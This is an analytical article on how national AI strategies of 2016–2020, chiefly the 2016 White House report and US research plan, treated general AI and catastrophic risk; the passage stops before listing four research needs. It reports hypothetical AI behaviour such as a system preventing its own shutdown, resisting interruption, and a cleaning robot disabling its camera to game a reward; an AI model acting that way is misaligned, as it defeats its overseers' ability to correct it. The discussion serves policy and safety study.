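# Artificial general intelligence and catastrophic risk in the first national AI strategies, 2016–2020

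## The first national AI strategies and the debate they were written in

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for artificial intelligence (AI). It typically covers which research the state will pay for, how companies and public offices should adopt the technology, and what standards developers should meet. Governments published their first such plans between 2016 and 2020. A few had no plan in those years but issued an official report that did the same job. The first-wave strategies are these plans and reports.

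The first national AI strategies appeared just after a public debate about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. In 2014 and 2015, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Elon Musk and several famous scientists, including Stephen Hawking, warned that such machines might escape human control and perhaps cause human extinction. Every government that then wrote an AI strategy had to decide whether to address these warnings and, if so, what to say.

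### How many strategies, and what was in them

Canada is usually credited with the first national AI strategy. Its government announced the C$125 million Pan-Canadian AI Strategy in March 2017 and chose CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, to run it. CIFAR's report *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018) listed 18 strategies by November 2018. Nine had funding and specific policies, while the rest were what Dutton called guiding documents, which set objectives for later policy and had no funding at first. The report's second edition (Kung, 2020) listed 28 strategies by the end of January 2020, from 27 countries and the European Union, with another 18 in preparation. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (AI Index, 2021), part of a yearly survey from Stanford University, listed 32 by December 2020, with 22 in preparation.

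The two lists from 2020 overlap almost entirely. The AI Index left out Denmark, which Kung had included, and added Colombia, Hungary, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Spain. The exact totals are uncertain, however. Kung excluded interim reports and consultation drafts, and so reclassified Australia and Italy, which the first edition had counted, as still developing a strategy. Dutton noted that a strategy could be a website, a white paper, a task force's report or a budget announcement, and that he could have missed some.

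The strategies also came from different kinds of government bodies. China's plan came from the State Council, the country's cabinet. Three federal ministries shared responsibility for Germany's, and NITI Aayog, a government policy institute, prepared India's.

Dutton and Kung both sorted the strategies' contents under eight headings: research, specialist talent, skills for the wider workforce, industrial policy, ethics, data and digital infrastructure, the use of AI in government, and inclusion. Fifteen of Dutton's 18 strategies mainly emphasized research or industry. France, for instance, set aside €1.5 billion for a network of research institutes, an open data policy and support for companies. But Kung found that most of the strategies from November 2018 to January 2020 either brought no new money or funded only a few items. Safety, if it appears anywhere in these surveys, comes under ethics,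 by which Dutton and Kung meant research on explainable and transparent AI and councils to draw up standards.

None of the eight headings covers the long-term safety of AI. Kung graded each strategy from 0 to 5 on how specific its measures were under each heading, so a strategy with a chapter on superintelligence could have received the same grades as one that never mentioned it. The surveys therefore cannot show which governments considered long-term safety, and finding out requires reading the strategies themselves.

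### Four kinds of document

An adopted strategy states the government's position, but commentators often quote other kinds of document as if they did too. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) records that the State Council issued China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. Ministries and provinces could take the plan as an instruction. The British counterpart is the AI Sector Deal of April 2018, a funded agreement between government and industry.

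An executive report contains analysis and recommendations from part of the government or from experts it has asked for advice. The White House report of October 2016 on the future of AI is one example. In late 2018 Dutton still listed the United States and Russia among the countries with AI policies but no coordinated strategy, and both Kung and the AI Index date the American strategy from 2019. The 2016 report is therefore missing from all their counts, although for more than two years it was the closest thing the country had to a national plan. Commissioned reviews can closely resemble the strategies that follow them. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, a former IBM executive, made 18 recommendations to the British government in October 2017, and many of them went into the Sector Deal six months later. The French strategy rests largely on a report by the mathematician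 and member of parliament Cédric Villani, though only the parts the government adopted became policy.

A research plan has the narrower purpose of guiding funding agencies on which scientific problems deserve public money. The United States published one alongside the White House report. The plan could list the safety of very capable systems as a research problem without including any position on whether or when such systems would exist.

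In April 2018, a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, published a long report on AI. Such a committee hears witnesses and makes recommendations, but these do not bind the government. Ministers reply in writing and are free to disagree. The AI Index mentions the committee's work in its entry on the British strategy, so it is easy to confuse the report with the strategy.

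### Narrow AI, general AI, superintelligence

Narrow AI performs specific tasks and cannot carry its ability over to unrelated ones. A program that reads X-rays, for example, cannot also draft a contract. General AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Government documents often call the two "weak" and "strong" AI. Philosophers, however, use "strong AI" for the claim that a machine could have a mind, so readers of a strategy have to check which meaning is intended.

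The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects. During this period, people called worries about general AI and superintelligence "long-term concerns" to distinguish them from worries about bias, privacy, jobs and the safety of systems already in use.

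An argument against one of these ideas may not apply to the others. A machine that did every office job about as well as the average employee would count as general AI but not as superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom asked experts about the two steps separately for this reason. Loss of control does not require general ability either. On 1 August 2012 a faulty trading program at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, sent a flood of unintended orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes. The program was far simpler than what most people mean by AI, but the staff could not find the fault in time, and one of their attempts to fix it made matters worse. The firm lost more than $400 million.

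Loss of control also differs from existential risk. The Knight case involved a loss of control but was nowhere near an existential risk, while people in full control of a powerful AI could use it to design a weapon that kills on an enormous scale. A government that reasoned "general AI is far off, so we need not worry about control" would have assumed, without argument, that loss of control requires general AI.

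### The debate of 2014–2016

Some computer scientists had this worry before it attracted publicity. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie, an AI pioneer, reported in 1973. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines thought the risk negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial.

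The argument reached a larger audience in the summer of 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gave it its fullest form. If people built a machine of roughly human general ability, Bostrom argued, it could help design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and the result might be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human ability far behind. High intelligence would not guarantee humane goals, since a system could in principle pursue almost any goal with great skill. Most goals would also give a system reason to acquire resources and prevent its own shutdown, because both would help it achieve them. The builders would therefore have to get the goals right before the machine became too capable for them to correct. The argument depends heavily on how fast machines would improve beyond the human level, since slow progress would give people time to notice and repair mistakes.

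Bostrom and his colleague Vincent Müller had also surveyed experts. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a questionnaire to about 550 people and received 170 answers. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. If such machines did arrive, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines far better than every human in most professions would follow within two years, and a 75% chance within thirty. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, which the questionnaire described as existential catastrophe.

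The sample is weak. Seventy-two of the answers came from people who had attended conferences on general AI in Oxford and had an obvious interest in the subject. On average, they put the probability of catastrophe at 24%, while the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers put it at 8%. This is reason to discount the headline number a good deal. The 8% is harder to discount, and is a remarkable figure for leading scientists to attach to their own field, though 29 people out of a hundred is a small sample.

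Celebrities brought the argument to the public. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, wrote an article that The Independent published as *Stephen Hawking*. They warned of autonomous weapons in the near term, economic upheaval in the medium term and, further ahead, machines that might repeatedly improve their own design. They wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, while the long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They also complained that hardly anyone outside four small non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the question.

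Elon Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that October. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) reported that he had called AI possibly the "biggest existential threat" and demanded an international regulatory framework. His words were more tentative in the longer quotation given in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which both Musk and Hawking advised. There he leans towards public supervision of the technology, by single states and perhaps also between them, and offers the remark about the existential threat as a guess. Hawking was blunter in December, telling an interviewer in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* that "full artificial intelligence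 could spell the end of the human race". The same article carried a milder opinion from Rollo Carpenter, who had built the conversation program Cleverbot. He expected full AI within a few decades but believed that people would stay in charge of it for "a decently long time".

Early in January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation concerned with existential risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico. The institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) dates the letter to 11 January and puts the first signatories at over 70. Thousands more signed later. The signatories include leading figures in machine learning, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the heads of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London.

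The letter is much calmer than the headlines that preceded it, and it does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". The signatories asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". People who feared human extinction and people who only wanted reliable software could both sign that, which probably explains why so many did. The letter is therefore poor evidence of how many researchers shared Hawking's fears, but it is good evidence that by 2015 the mainstream of the field regarded the control of AI systems as a respectable research subject. Within days, Musk gave $10 million for research grants, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

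In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one in Seoul. Google DeepMind says that over 200 million people watched and considers the result to have come a decade early. AlphaGo could only play Go, yet it moved governments more visibly than any of the warnings had. President Park Geun-hye of South Korea soon announced about $860 million for AI by 2020. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* quotes her as calling the country lucky to have had the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late, by which she meant too late to compete. The evidence for China is thinner. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* reports that two unnamed professors who had advised the government told the *New York Times* that AlphaGo's victories over Asian champions played a role in the ambitions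 of the 2017 plan. In both countries, officials took the match as a lesson about falling behind.

### Four ways to treat the concerns

The authors of a strategy, then, had a well-publicised set of long-term concerns in front of them and four ways to deal with it.

Governments could say nothing about concerns over artificial general intelligence and catastrophic risk. Silence is the hardest of the four responses to interpret, because it looks the same whether the drafters had never heard of the concerns, thought them foolish, or left them to another department.

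A national strategy could exclude concerns about general AI by how it defined its subject. Strategies that did this distinguish narrow from general AI, or weak from strong, near the beginning and state that they cover only the narrow or weak kind. Their writers plainly knew of the distinction, but some gave a reason for the choice and others did not. A definition alone is not an argument that general AI is impossible or distant.

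Governments could mention the concerns about artificial general intelligence and set them aside, as the White House did in 2016. This approach gives readers reasons they can test.

A strategy could also commit the government to act, whether by funding research, assigning a body to follow progress, making a rule, or holding talks with other states. A promise only to monitor developments falls between setting the concerns aside and acting on them, and its value depends on whether anyone in particular has to do the monitoring. A government may also combine two treatments in the same document, judging superintelligence too remote to regulate but still funding research on how to control it.

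## The White House report of 2016 and its argument for setting superintelligence aside

The United States was one of the first countries to give official reasons for setting superintelligence aside. The reasons take up about half a page of the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a White House report dated 12 October 2016. Most of the report covers other topics, such as self-driving cars, drones, fairness and research funding.

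### How officials prepared the report

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced four public workshops on AI and a report later that year. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016), the announcement mentioned the difficulty of predicting and controlling AI. Officials later added a fifth workshop. More than 2,000 people attended in person, and a public request for comments brought 161 replies.

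A new subcommittee then wrote the report. Its members came from 20 departments and agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, and from several White House offices. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who was then the government's deputy chief technology officer, co-chaired it. The National Science and Technology Council coordinates science policy across the executive branch, and its Committee on Technology reviewed the text and agreed with it.

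One workshop, on 28 June in Pittsburgh, dealt with safety and control. CPS-VO's *Invitation to attend White House / CMU Safe AI workshop* (2016) explained that the subject was chosen because many practitioners believed safety and control were becoming more important to the adoption of AI than better algorithms. The host, Carnegie Mellon University (2016), illustrated the problem with an autonomous vehicle driving through a highway construction zone on a rainy night. For a technical workshop held the day before, Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists speakers including Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter of 2015.

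The report's section on safety and control draws on these meetings. It quotes at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Amodei and colleagues that uses a cleaning robot as its example. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster, switch off its own camera if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The drafters wrote that researchers were making slow progress on such problems, and that AI needed to become a mature engineering field like those that produce aircraft and bridges.

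One can worry about this robot without believing in superintelligence. Bostrom also feared a machine that pursues its stated goal in a way its makers never intended, but on a far larger scale. The report's section on safety never mentions superintelligence, which the report discusses about 25 pages earlier.

### The passage on general AI

The National Science and Technology Council wrote that a "broad chasm" separated general AI from the narrow AI of the day, and that decades of attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow systems had made little headway.

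The report then described the intelligence explosion. If the resulting machines controlled many critical systems, people could end up "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The report called this a dystopian vision and a long-standing subject of science fiction that statements by some industry leaders had recently publicized. It contrasted this with a more positive view, which it attributed to many researchers, of AI systems as helpers and teammates. A footnote added that an explosion was far from certain and that machine intelligence might keep rising gradually even after passing the human level.

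The case for setting the fears aside then runs as follows:

1. General AI will not arrive for at least decades.
2. The right policies for the near and medium term are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are justified.
3. The best way to prepare for the long-term risks is to tackle present risks to security, privacy and safety, while investing in some research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.
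4. Long-term concerns should therefore have little impact on current policy, and should not be its main driver.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If the same policies are right in either case, it hardly matters when general AI arrives. The first premise could not support the conclusion alone, because some dangers that are decades away need work now. But it makes the second more plausible, since a government with more time can put off more of its preparations.

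The report also states its conclusion in a weaker and a stronger form. Few people in 2016 would have disputed the weaker one, that superintelligence should not be the "main driver" of AI policy, ahead of jobs, road safety and discrimination. But it does not follow that superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy", which is a much stronger claim.

### How far away general AI was

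For the first premise, the drafters relied on what they called the consensus of private-sector experts. They were more specific in their covering letter, which calls machines with broad, human-level intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years (before late 2036). A footnote gives expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away, so the consensus had exceptions.

The drafters had good reasons for caution. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. Narrow AI also seemed to need a separate method for each application, and the drafters thought it was a mistake to extrapolate from success at one task to general intelligence. But they also cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That finding gives equal reason to distrust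 confident predictions that general AI will arrive by 2030 and that it will not arrive before 2036.

In its chapter on monitoring progress, the National Science and Technology Council cited a survey by Müller and Bostrom that fits poorly with the estimate of "at least decades". Half of the respondents thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040, only 24 years after the report. Müller and Bostrom also asked about existential catastrophe, but the White House summary leaves out those answers.

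Müller and Bostrom asked about machines able to do most human professions. They avoided the phrase "artificial general intelligence" because they thought it would tie the survey to one camp. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They could answer "never", but only seven of the 170 said that the chance would never reach 50%.

The invitations went to four groups, and their answers differ. The last column of the table is a rough calculation rather than a survey result. It estimates the chance for 2036, when the White House's 20 years end, from a straight line between each group's 10% and 50% years.

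| Group | Replies | Median year for 10% | Median year for 50% | Rough chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 31% |
| Conferences on general AI, Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 41% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 31% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 28% |

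The 2040 estimate depends heavily on the people at the Oxford conferences, who gave the earliest median and made up the largest group. The other three groups put the 50% point around 2050. People who thought the whole idea was confused may also have declined to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of the people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether skeptics were less likely to reply.

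Even so, the most cited authors gave roughly a 28% chance by 2036, which few people would call "very unlikely". Different definitions explain part of the gap, because doing most professions as well as a typical person is easier than matching people on every cognitive task. The survey still gives little support for the covering letter's confidence.

Forecasts still differ widely in 2026. In July, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website, put the arrival of the first general AI system at October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median of 2050 for its panel of experts and 2047 for people with strong forecasting records, assuming general AI arrives before 2100. The institute sets a very high bar, requiring the system to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical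 occupation. It has also said that its median expert seems to be underestimating progress substantially. The Metaculus date falls within the White House's 20 years, while the expert panel's median falls more than a decade after them. The first premise may yet prove right, but the drafters made it sound more certain than it was.

### Whether the policies would be the same

A small decision table with invented numbers helps to test the second premise. Suppose a government already does what it should about present risks and can add a programme of long-term safety research at a cost of 1 unit. If the fears are justified, the expected loss without the programme is *L*, and the research removes a fraction *r* of it.

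| | Fears not justified | Fears justified |
|---|---|---|
| Present risks only | 0 | −*L* |
| Present risks plus long-term research | −1 | −1 − (1 − *r*)*L* |

Let *p* be the probability that the fears are justified. If the research costs 1 unit, it pays for itself when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than 1. Suppose the loss, *L*, is 10,000 units and the share of it that the research removes, *r*, is 1%. The research then breaks even if *p* is 1%. If *p* is 5%, the expected benefit is 5 units. If *p* is 0.5%, the expected benefit is only half a unit, and the government would do better to spend the money elsewhere.

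The extra programme would therefore be a waste if the danger is too improbable, if work on present systems already provides the same protection, or if early research achieves almost nothing because nobody can make a machine safe without knowing how it will work. The view that early research would achieve little was respectable in 2016, when researchers told the White House that they saw no clear path to general AI.

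But the White House premise is about what a government should do *if* the fears are justified, which is the right-hand column alone. In that column *p* is 1, and a programme that costs 1 unit saves 100. The two columns have the same best policy only if early research is close to useless.

The word "almost" makes the premise somewhat more defensible. The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and a programme on long-term safety would have been a small addition, so the two policies would have had almost identical budgets. But a small difference in spending can still make a large difference to the outcome.

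A government could also wait for signs that general AI is coming and pay for the research then. Suppose *p* is 5% and a clear warning comes if and only if the fears are justified. If late research works as well as early research, waiting is the better choice. The government pays only in the 5% of cases where it needs the work, and its expected net benefit is 4.95 units, against 4 for starting at once. Now suppose the research takes twenty years and the warning comes five years before general AI, so late research removes only 0.2% of the loss. The net benefit of waiting falls to 0.95. With these numbers, waiting is better only if late research keeps more than 81% of its effect.

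The second premise therefore depends on how long the research takes compared with how much warning there will be. The drafters discussed neither. Training researchers and building a new field can easily take ten years or more, and the National Science and Technology Council itself reported that major advances in computer science had often taken 15 years or longer to get from the laboratory to industry. The council used this to argue for steady funding of AI in general, but the argument applies just as well to safety research.

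In its passage on superintelligence, the White House called for research on longer-term capabilities and their challenges, and the companion research plan included long-term safety. But none of the report's numbered recommendations mentions such research by name. The two closest are for more basic and long-term AI research, and for AI professionals and safety professionals to build a mature field of AI safety engineering. The White House therefore conceded that the fears justified some extra work. The remaining dispute was over how much, and whether anything beyond research was needed.

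### Present risks as preparation

The third premise is the most appealing part of the argument, because people who learn to test, secure and correct today's AI systems will be better at doing so with stronger ones. Near-term and long-term work also overlap in subject matter. In his submission to the White House, Bostrom listed scalable oversight and reward hacking among the topics most useful for long-term concerns, and both appear in the cleaning-robot problems the report quotes.

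Some methods for making current AI safe may not work for superintelligence. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told the Pittsburgh workshop that the best protection available was extensive testing, in which developers write a long list of bad outcomes and build a specialised test for each. This works when people can think of the bad outcomes beforehand. The National Science and Technology Council described a case where they had not, in which a program for captioning photographs labelled some dark-skinned faces as gorillas, although it had done well in tests on photographs overall. The Council concluded that testing should have been more thorough. That is sensible advice for photo captions, where the company can apologise and repair the program. A list of foreseeable failures is much weaker protection against a machine that can find strategies its testers would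 never think of, especially if people cannot correct the machine after its first serious failure.

Bostrom's list also included keeping a machine from resisting interruption, which developers don't practice by building a captioning program. Work on present risks is probably a good foundation for work on later ones, but the White House called it the *best* way to build capacity without comparing it with any other.

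### Milestones and the president's remarks

Because the White House preferred to wait, it needed a way to tell when to stop waiting. At the workshops, officials asked researchers what would show that general AI was getting close, and the answers fell into three groups.

Some researchers expected narrow systems to broaden gradually, and their milestone was a robot that could do the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others looked for a single method that could do the work of several separate ones. Still others were waiting for solutions to particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned from one task to another. The report's example was a model that learns to translate English to Spanish and, as a result, learns to translate Chinese to French or write Russian poetry much faster.

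By 2023, large language models had gone a long way towards the second and third milestones. A single model could translate between many languages, write verse in Russian and produce working computer code. Progress on the housecleaning robot has been slower. This mixed result shows a weakness in the approach, because the list sets no threshold for how many milestones must be reached and includes no guidance on what the government should do when one is.

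The National Science and Technology Council recommended that the subcommittee monitor progress and report regularly to senior officials, and that industry keep the government informed about how soon it expected to reach milestones. Companies had no legal duty to do so. The Council also warned that progress would be harder to follow if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive. The administration that was to receive the reports left office three months after the document was published.

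President Barack Obama made a similar argument in an interview with *Wired* magazine, which MIT News dates to the same day as the report's covering letter. He distinguished "generalized" from "specialized" AI and, in the extract reprinted in Chorus.fm's *Barack Obama on AI, Medical Research, Self Driving Cars and the Future*, associated the former with science fiction and films such as *The Matrix*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep superintelligent machines under control, published more of his remarks in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Obama thought general AI was still a reasonably long way off and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. He saw some sense in having benchmarks, as a precaution, that would show when general intelligence was approaching. He said later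 generations would "see it coming and figure it out" if it came in three or five decades.

Obama's version makes it easier to see that the waiting strategy assumes people will have time to figure out general AI once they see it coming. They might well see it coming, but he gave no reason to think they would then have that time.

### Two responses from people who took superintelligence seriously

MIRI called the result "very promising", and singled out the report's acknowledgement of the debate and its call for research on longer-term capabilities. It also noted that the report discussed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and cited a MIRI paper on the history of failed AI predictions. Two years earlier, Hawking and his co-authors had complained that hardly anyone outside a few small institutes worked on the problem. By that standard, even a short official passage that treated it as a legitimate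 subject for research was progress. MIRI's response is good evidence that the White House had not dismissed the concerns outright, but it does little to support the second premise, which MIRI quoted without assessing.

Bill Hibbard, who wrote the 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines*, was much less pleased. The White House had written that many people compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) said it was better compared to the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He argued that because minds have a physical basis, technology will inevitably produce brains as good as human ones and then better ones. He said natural brains are all roughly similar in intelligence, but artificial ones would vary as much as buildings and ships do. Rich people would buy bigger brains and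 use them to get richer. Eventually, ordinary humans would be unable to follow the discussions in which the most intelligent machines settled policy.

Hibbard's "inevitably" is unjustified. If minds are physical, machines with human-level minds are possible, but it does not follow that anyone will build one, let alone by a given date. He also suspected that officials had knowingly played down the impact of AI to avoid alarming the public, but gave no evidence for this.

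Hibbard's policy proposal is more damaging to the White House argument. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and the government to search for powerful AI systems much as it searches for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The White House had recommended open data and some transparency in state and local systems that federal grants pay for. A government that shared Hibbard's fears would have had reason to go much further, and to start soon. His proposal may be unwise or unworkable, and he admitted that openness could help people with bad intentions. But it is a near-term policy that depends on whether the fears are justified, and the second premise allows for almost no such policies.

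### Felten's case against an intelligence explosion

Felten returned to the subject in January 2018, after leaving the government, with the first of four blog posts published through Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In that post, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he called himself a "Singularity skeptic". The singularity is another name for the moment when machine intelligence explodes in capability. The posts give Felten's personal views fifteen months after the report, so they cannot prove what its drafters thought, but they contain an argument for doubts that the report had confined to a footnote.

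Felten began by explaining that in a literal singularity, the growth rate of intelligence would become infinite. Exponential growth does not lead to this, since even a savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially. He added that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, objected in the comments that human output had done so over most of history. Population growth, for example, had risen from about 0.001% a year to 1%. Christiano agreed that this could not go on forever, but he thought the useful question was whether growth could still reach 10% or 100% a year, which most people would call a singularity, though not in the mathematical sense.

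The second post, also on the Princeton CITP blog, contains Felten's main argument. Computing power had grown exponentially for decades and chess algorithms had improved at a similar pace, yet the playing strength of chess programs had risen only linearly. Felten measured strength by the Elo rating, in which a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64% of the game points. The design of AI systems may follow the same pattern. If a machine improves at a rate proportional to its own intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially. But if the rate is proportional only to the *logarithm* of its intelligence, every tenfold gain in intelligence adds the same amount to the speed of progress. Intelligence after time *T* then grows roughly as *T* log *T*, barely faster than linearly, and there is no intelligence explosion.

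Felten found it "very plausible" that machine design works this way, but did not claim to know it. He thought that people who predict an explosion have the burden of proof. This is a fair reply to anyone who considers an explosion certain, but a less convincing basis for policy, because governments do not usually wait for proof of a danger before deciding whether to prepare for it.

Readers pointed out that the straight line depends on the choice of scale. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepted that exponentiating a linear measure produces an exponential one that predicts the results of games equally well. He defended Elo as the more natural scale because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI. When a commenter replied that players can only be ranked, so any number attached to them is arbitrary, Felten called this "arguably correct for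 chess", a large concession because chess was his main example.

Felten also argued, without relying on the scale, that chess programs cannot improve beyond perfect play. He cited an estimate that perfect play would have a rating of about 3600, while Stockfish stood at about 3400 and DeepMind's AlphaZero perhaps at 3500. At the usual gain of 50 points a year, progress would stop within a few years. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, he extended the idea to tasks such as image recognition, where performance is measured by error rate. He argued that AI adds no value while people make fewer errors. Its value jumps when it overtakes them and levels off as its errors approach zero, so a graph of its value over a long period looks like a single step.

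Chess and image labelling both have a best possible score, not far above what people or machines already achieve, but nobody knows of a similar limit for scientific research or computer design. One commenter also asked whether a sudden improvement at nearly every task would itself transform human life. Felten left the connections between tasks, which are central to general AI, for a later post.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar case at greater length, arguing that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not supported well enough. If he and Felten are right, people will have more time to notice and correct mistakes, and waiting becomes a better strategy. But their arguments are about the speed of improvement, and do not show that general AI is far away or that people could control it once it arrived.

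### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known recent argument against building AI policy around superintelligence also comes from Princeton. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

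Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their argument on the delay between inventing a technology and using it. Better AI methods have to become useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity at first because redesigning their buildings and production lines around it took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly in the areas where mistakes are most dangerous, such as medicine, because of safety rules and caution. They also doubt that "superintelligence" is a helpful idea. They focus instead on power, meaning the ability to change the world, which people have always increased with tools. They think people can keep control of very capable AI systems through familiar means such as auditing, monitoring and limits on what a system may access.

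Narayanan and Kapoor reach a conclusion close to that of the White House in 2016, but they reject its second premise because they think the two outlooks lead to very different policies. Someone who expects superintelligence soon may want to restrict powerful AI to a few closely supervised companies. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would make society more fragile by concentrating power and creating single points of failure. They instead recommend building resilience through stronger defences against cyberattacks and other harms, whatever their source, and more effort to reduce uncertainty about AI.

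This position is more candid than "almost exactly the same", because it accounts for what a government could lose by choosing wrongly. The decision table above also requires a probability, *p*, that nobody knows how to estimate. This position avoids that difficulty, because better cyber defences are worth having whether *p* is 0.1% or 20%.

The argument's weak point is its reliance on slow adoption. Hospitals and factories may take decades to reorganise around AI, but an AI company can use a new system in its own research on the day training ends. If the dangerous step is AI that speeds up AI research, that step can happen before most of the economy has adopted AI.

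## Long-term safety as a research goal in United States policy

Along with its report on the future of AI, the White House published a research plan for federal agencies, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The plan got less press than the report, as the Computing Research Association (2016) noted, but it went further on long-term safety. It lists four topics for research on longer-term capabilities. In the report, officials had asked for such research without naming topics, and had argued that superintelligence should have little impact on current policy.

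### Research that companies would not pay for

A task force of officials from science, defence and intelligence agencies wrote the plan. Its co-chairs were Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. Matheny had published a paper called *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* in 2007, so at least one co-chair knew the subject well.

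The task force was instructed to focus on research that industry was unlikely to fund. Its members assumed that companies would spend too little on some important research because it is a public good, whose results benefit everyone, including competitors who paid nothing. They also pointed out that research can take a long time. The foundations of deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, date from the 1960s but took more than 30 years to produce useful results.

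The task force wrote, much as the White House report had, that most researchers believed general AI was "still decades away". The report gave long-term concerns little weight for this reason, but by the plan's reasoning the distance was a reason for the government to start funding research, since companies have little interest in results they cannot sell for decades. The task force applied this argument only to building general AI, which it recommended as a research goal. The argument applies at least as well to making general AI safe, because no company could keep the benefits of preventing a catastrophe for itself.

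### Safety and the wrong goal

The fourth of the plan's seven strategies is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. The task force gave four reasons why this is difficult. A system may meet situations that its designers did not consider. If it keeps learning after its release, its behaviour may become hard to predict. People may respond to it in different ways, which affects how safely it works. And programmers may give it the wrong goal, which the task force called goal misspecification.

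Goal misspecification happens because it is hard to translate what people want into computer instructions. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase to finish sooner. The task force credited its list of difficulties to a March 2015 Defense Department presentation on autonomous systems, so people working on military robots evidently knew about the problem too.

The drafters asked for more investment in five areas of safety research, the last of which was "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". Value alignment means making a system's goals match what its designers or users intend. In a footnote they recommended four works on AI safety, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which uses a cleaning robot as its example, and *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy. Strategy 4 doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction, but the recommended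 works between them discuss both at length.

### The four research needs

The passage on long-term safety is only two sentences long. It states that AI systems may eventually become capable of recursive self-improvement, in which software makes substantial changes to itself, and lists four things that researchers should develop to keep such systems safe.

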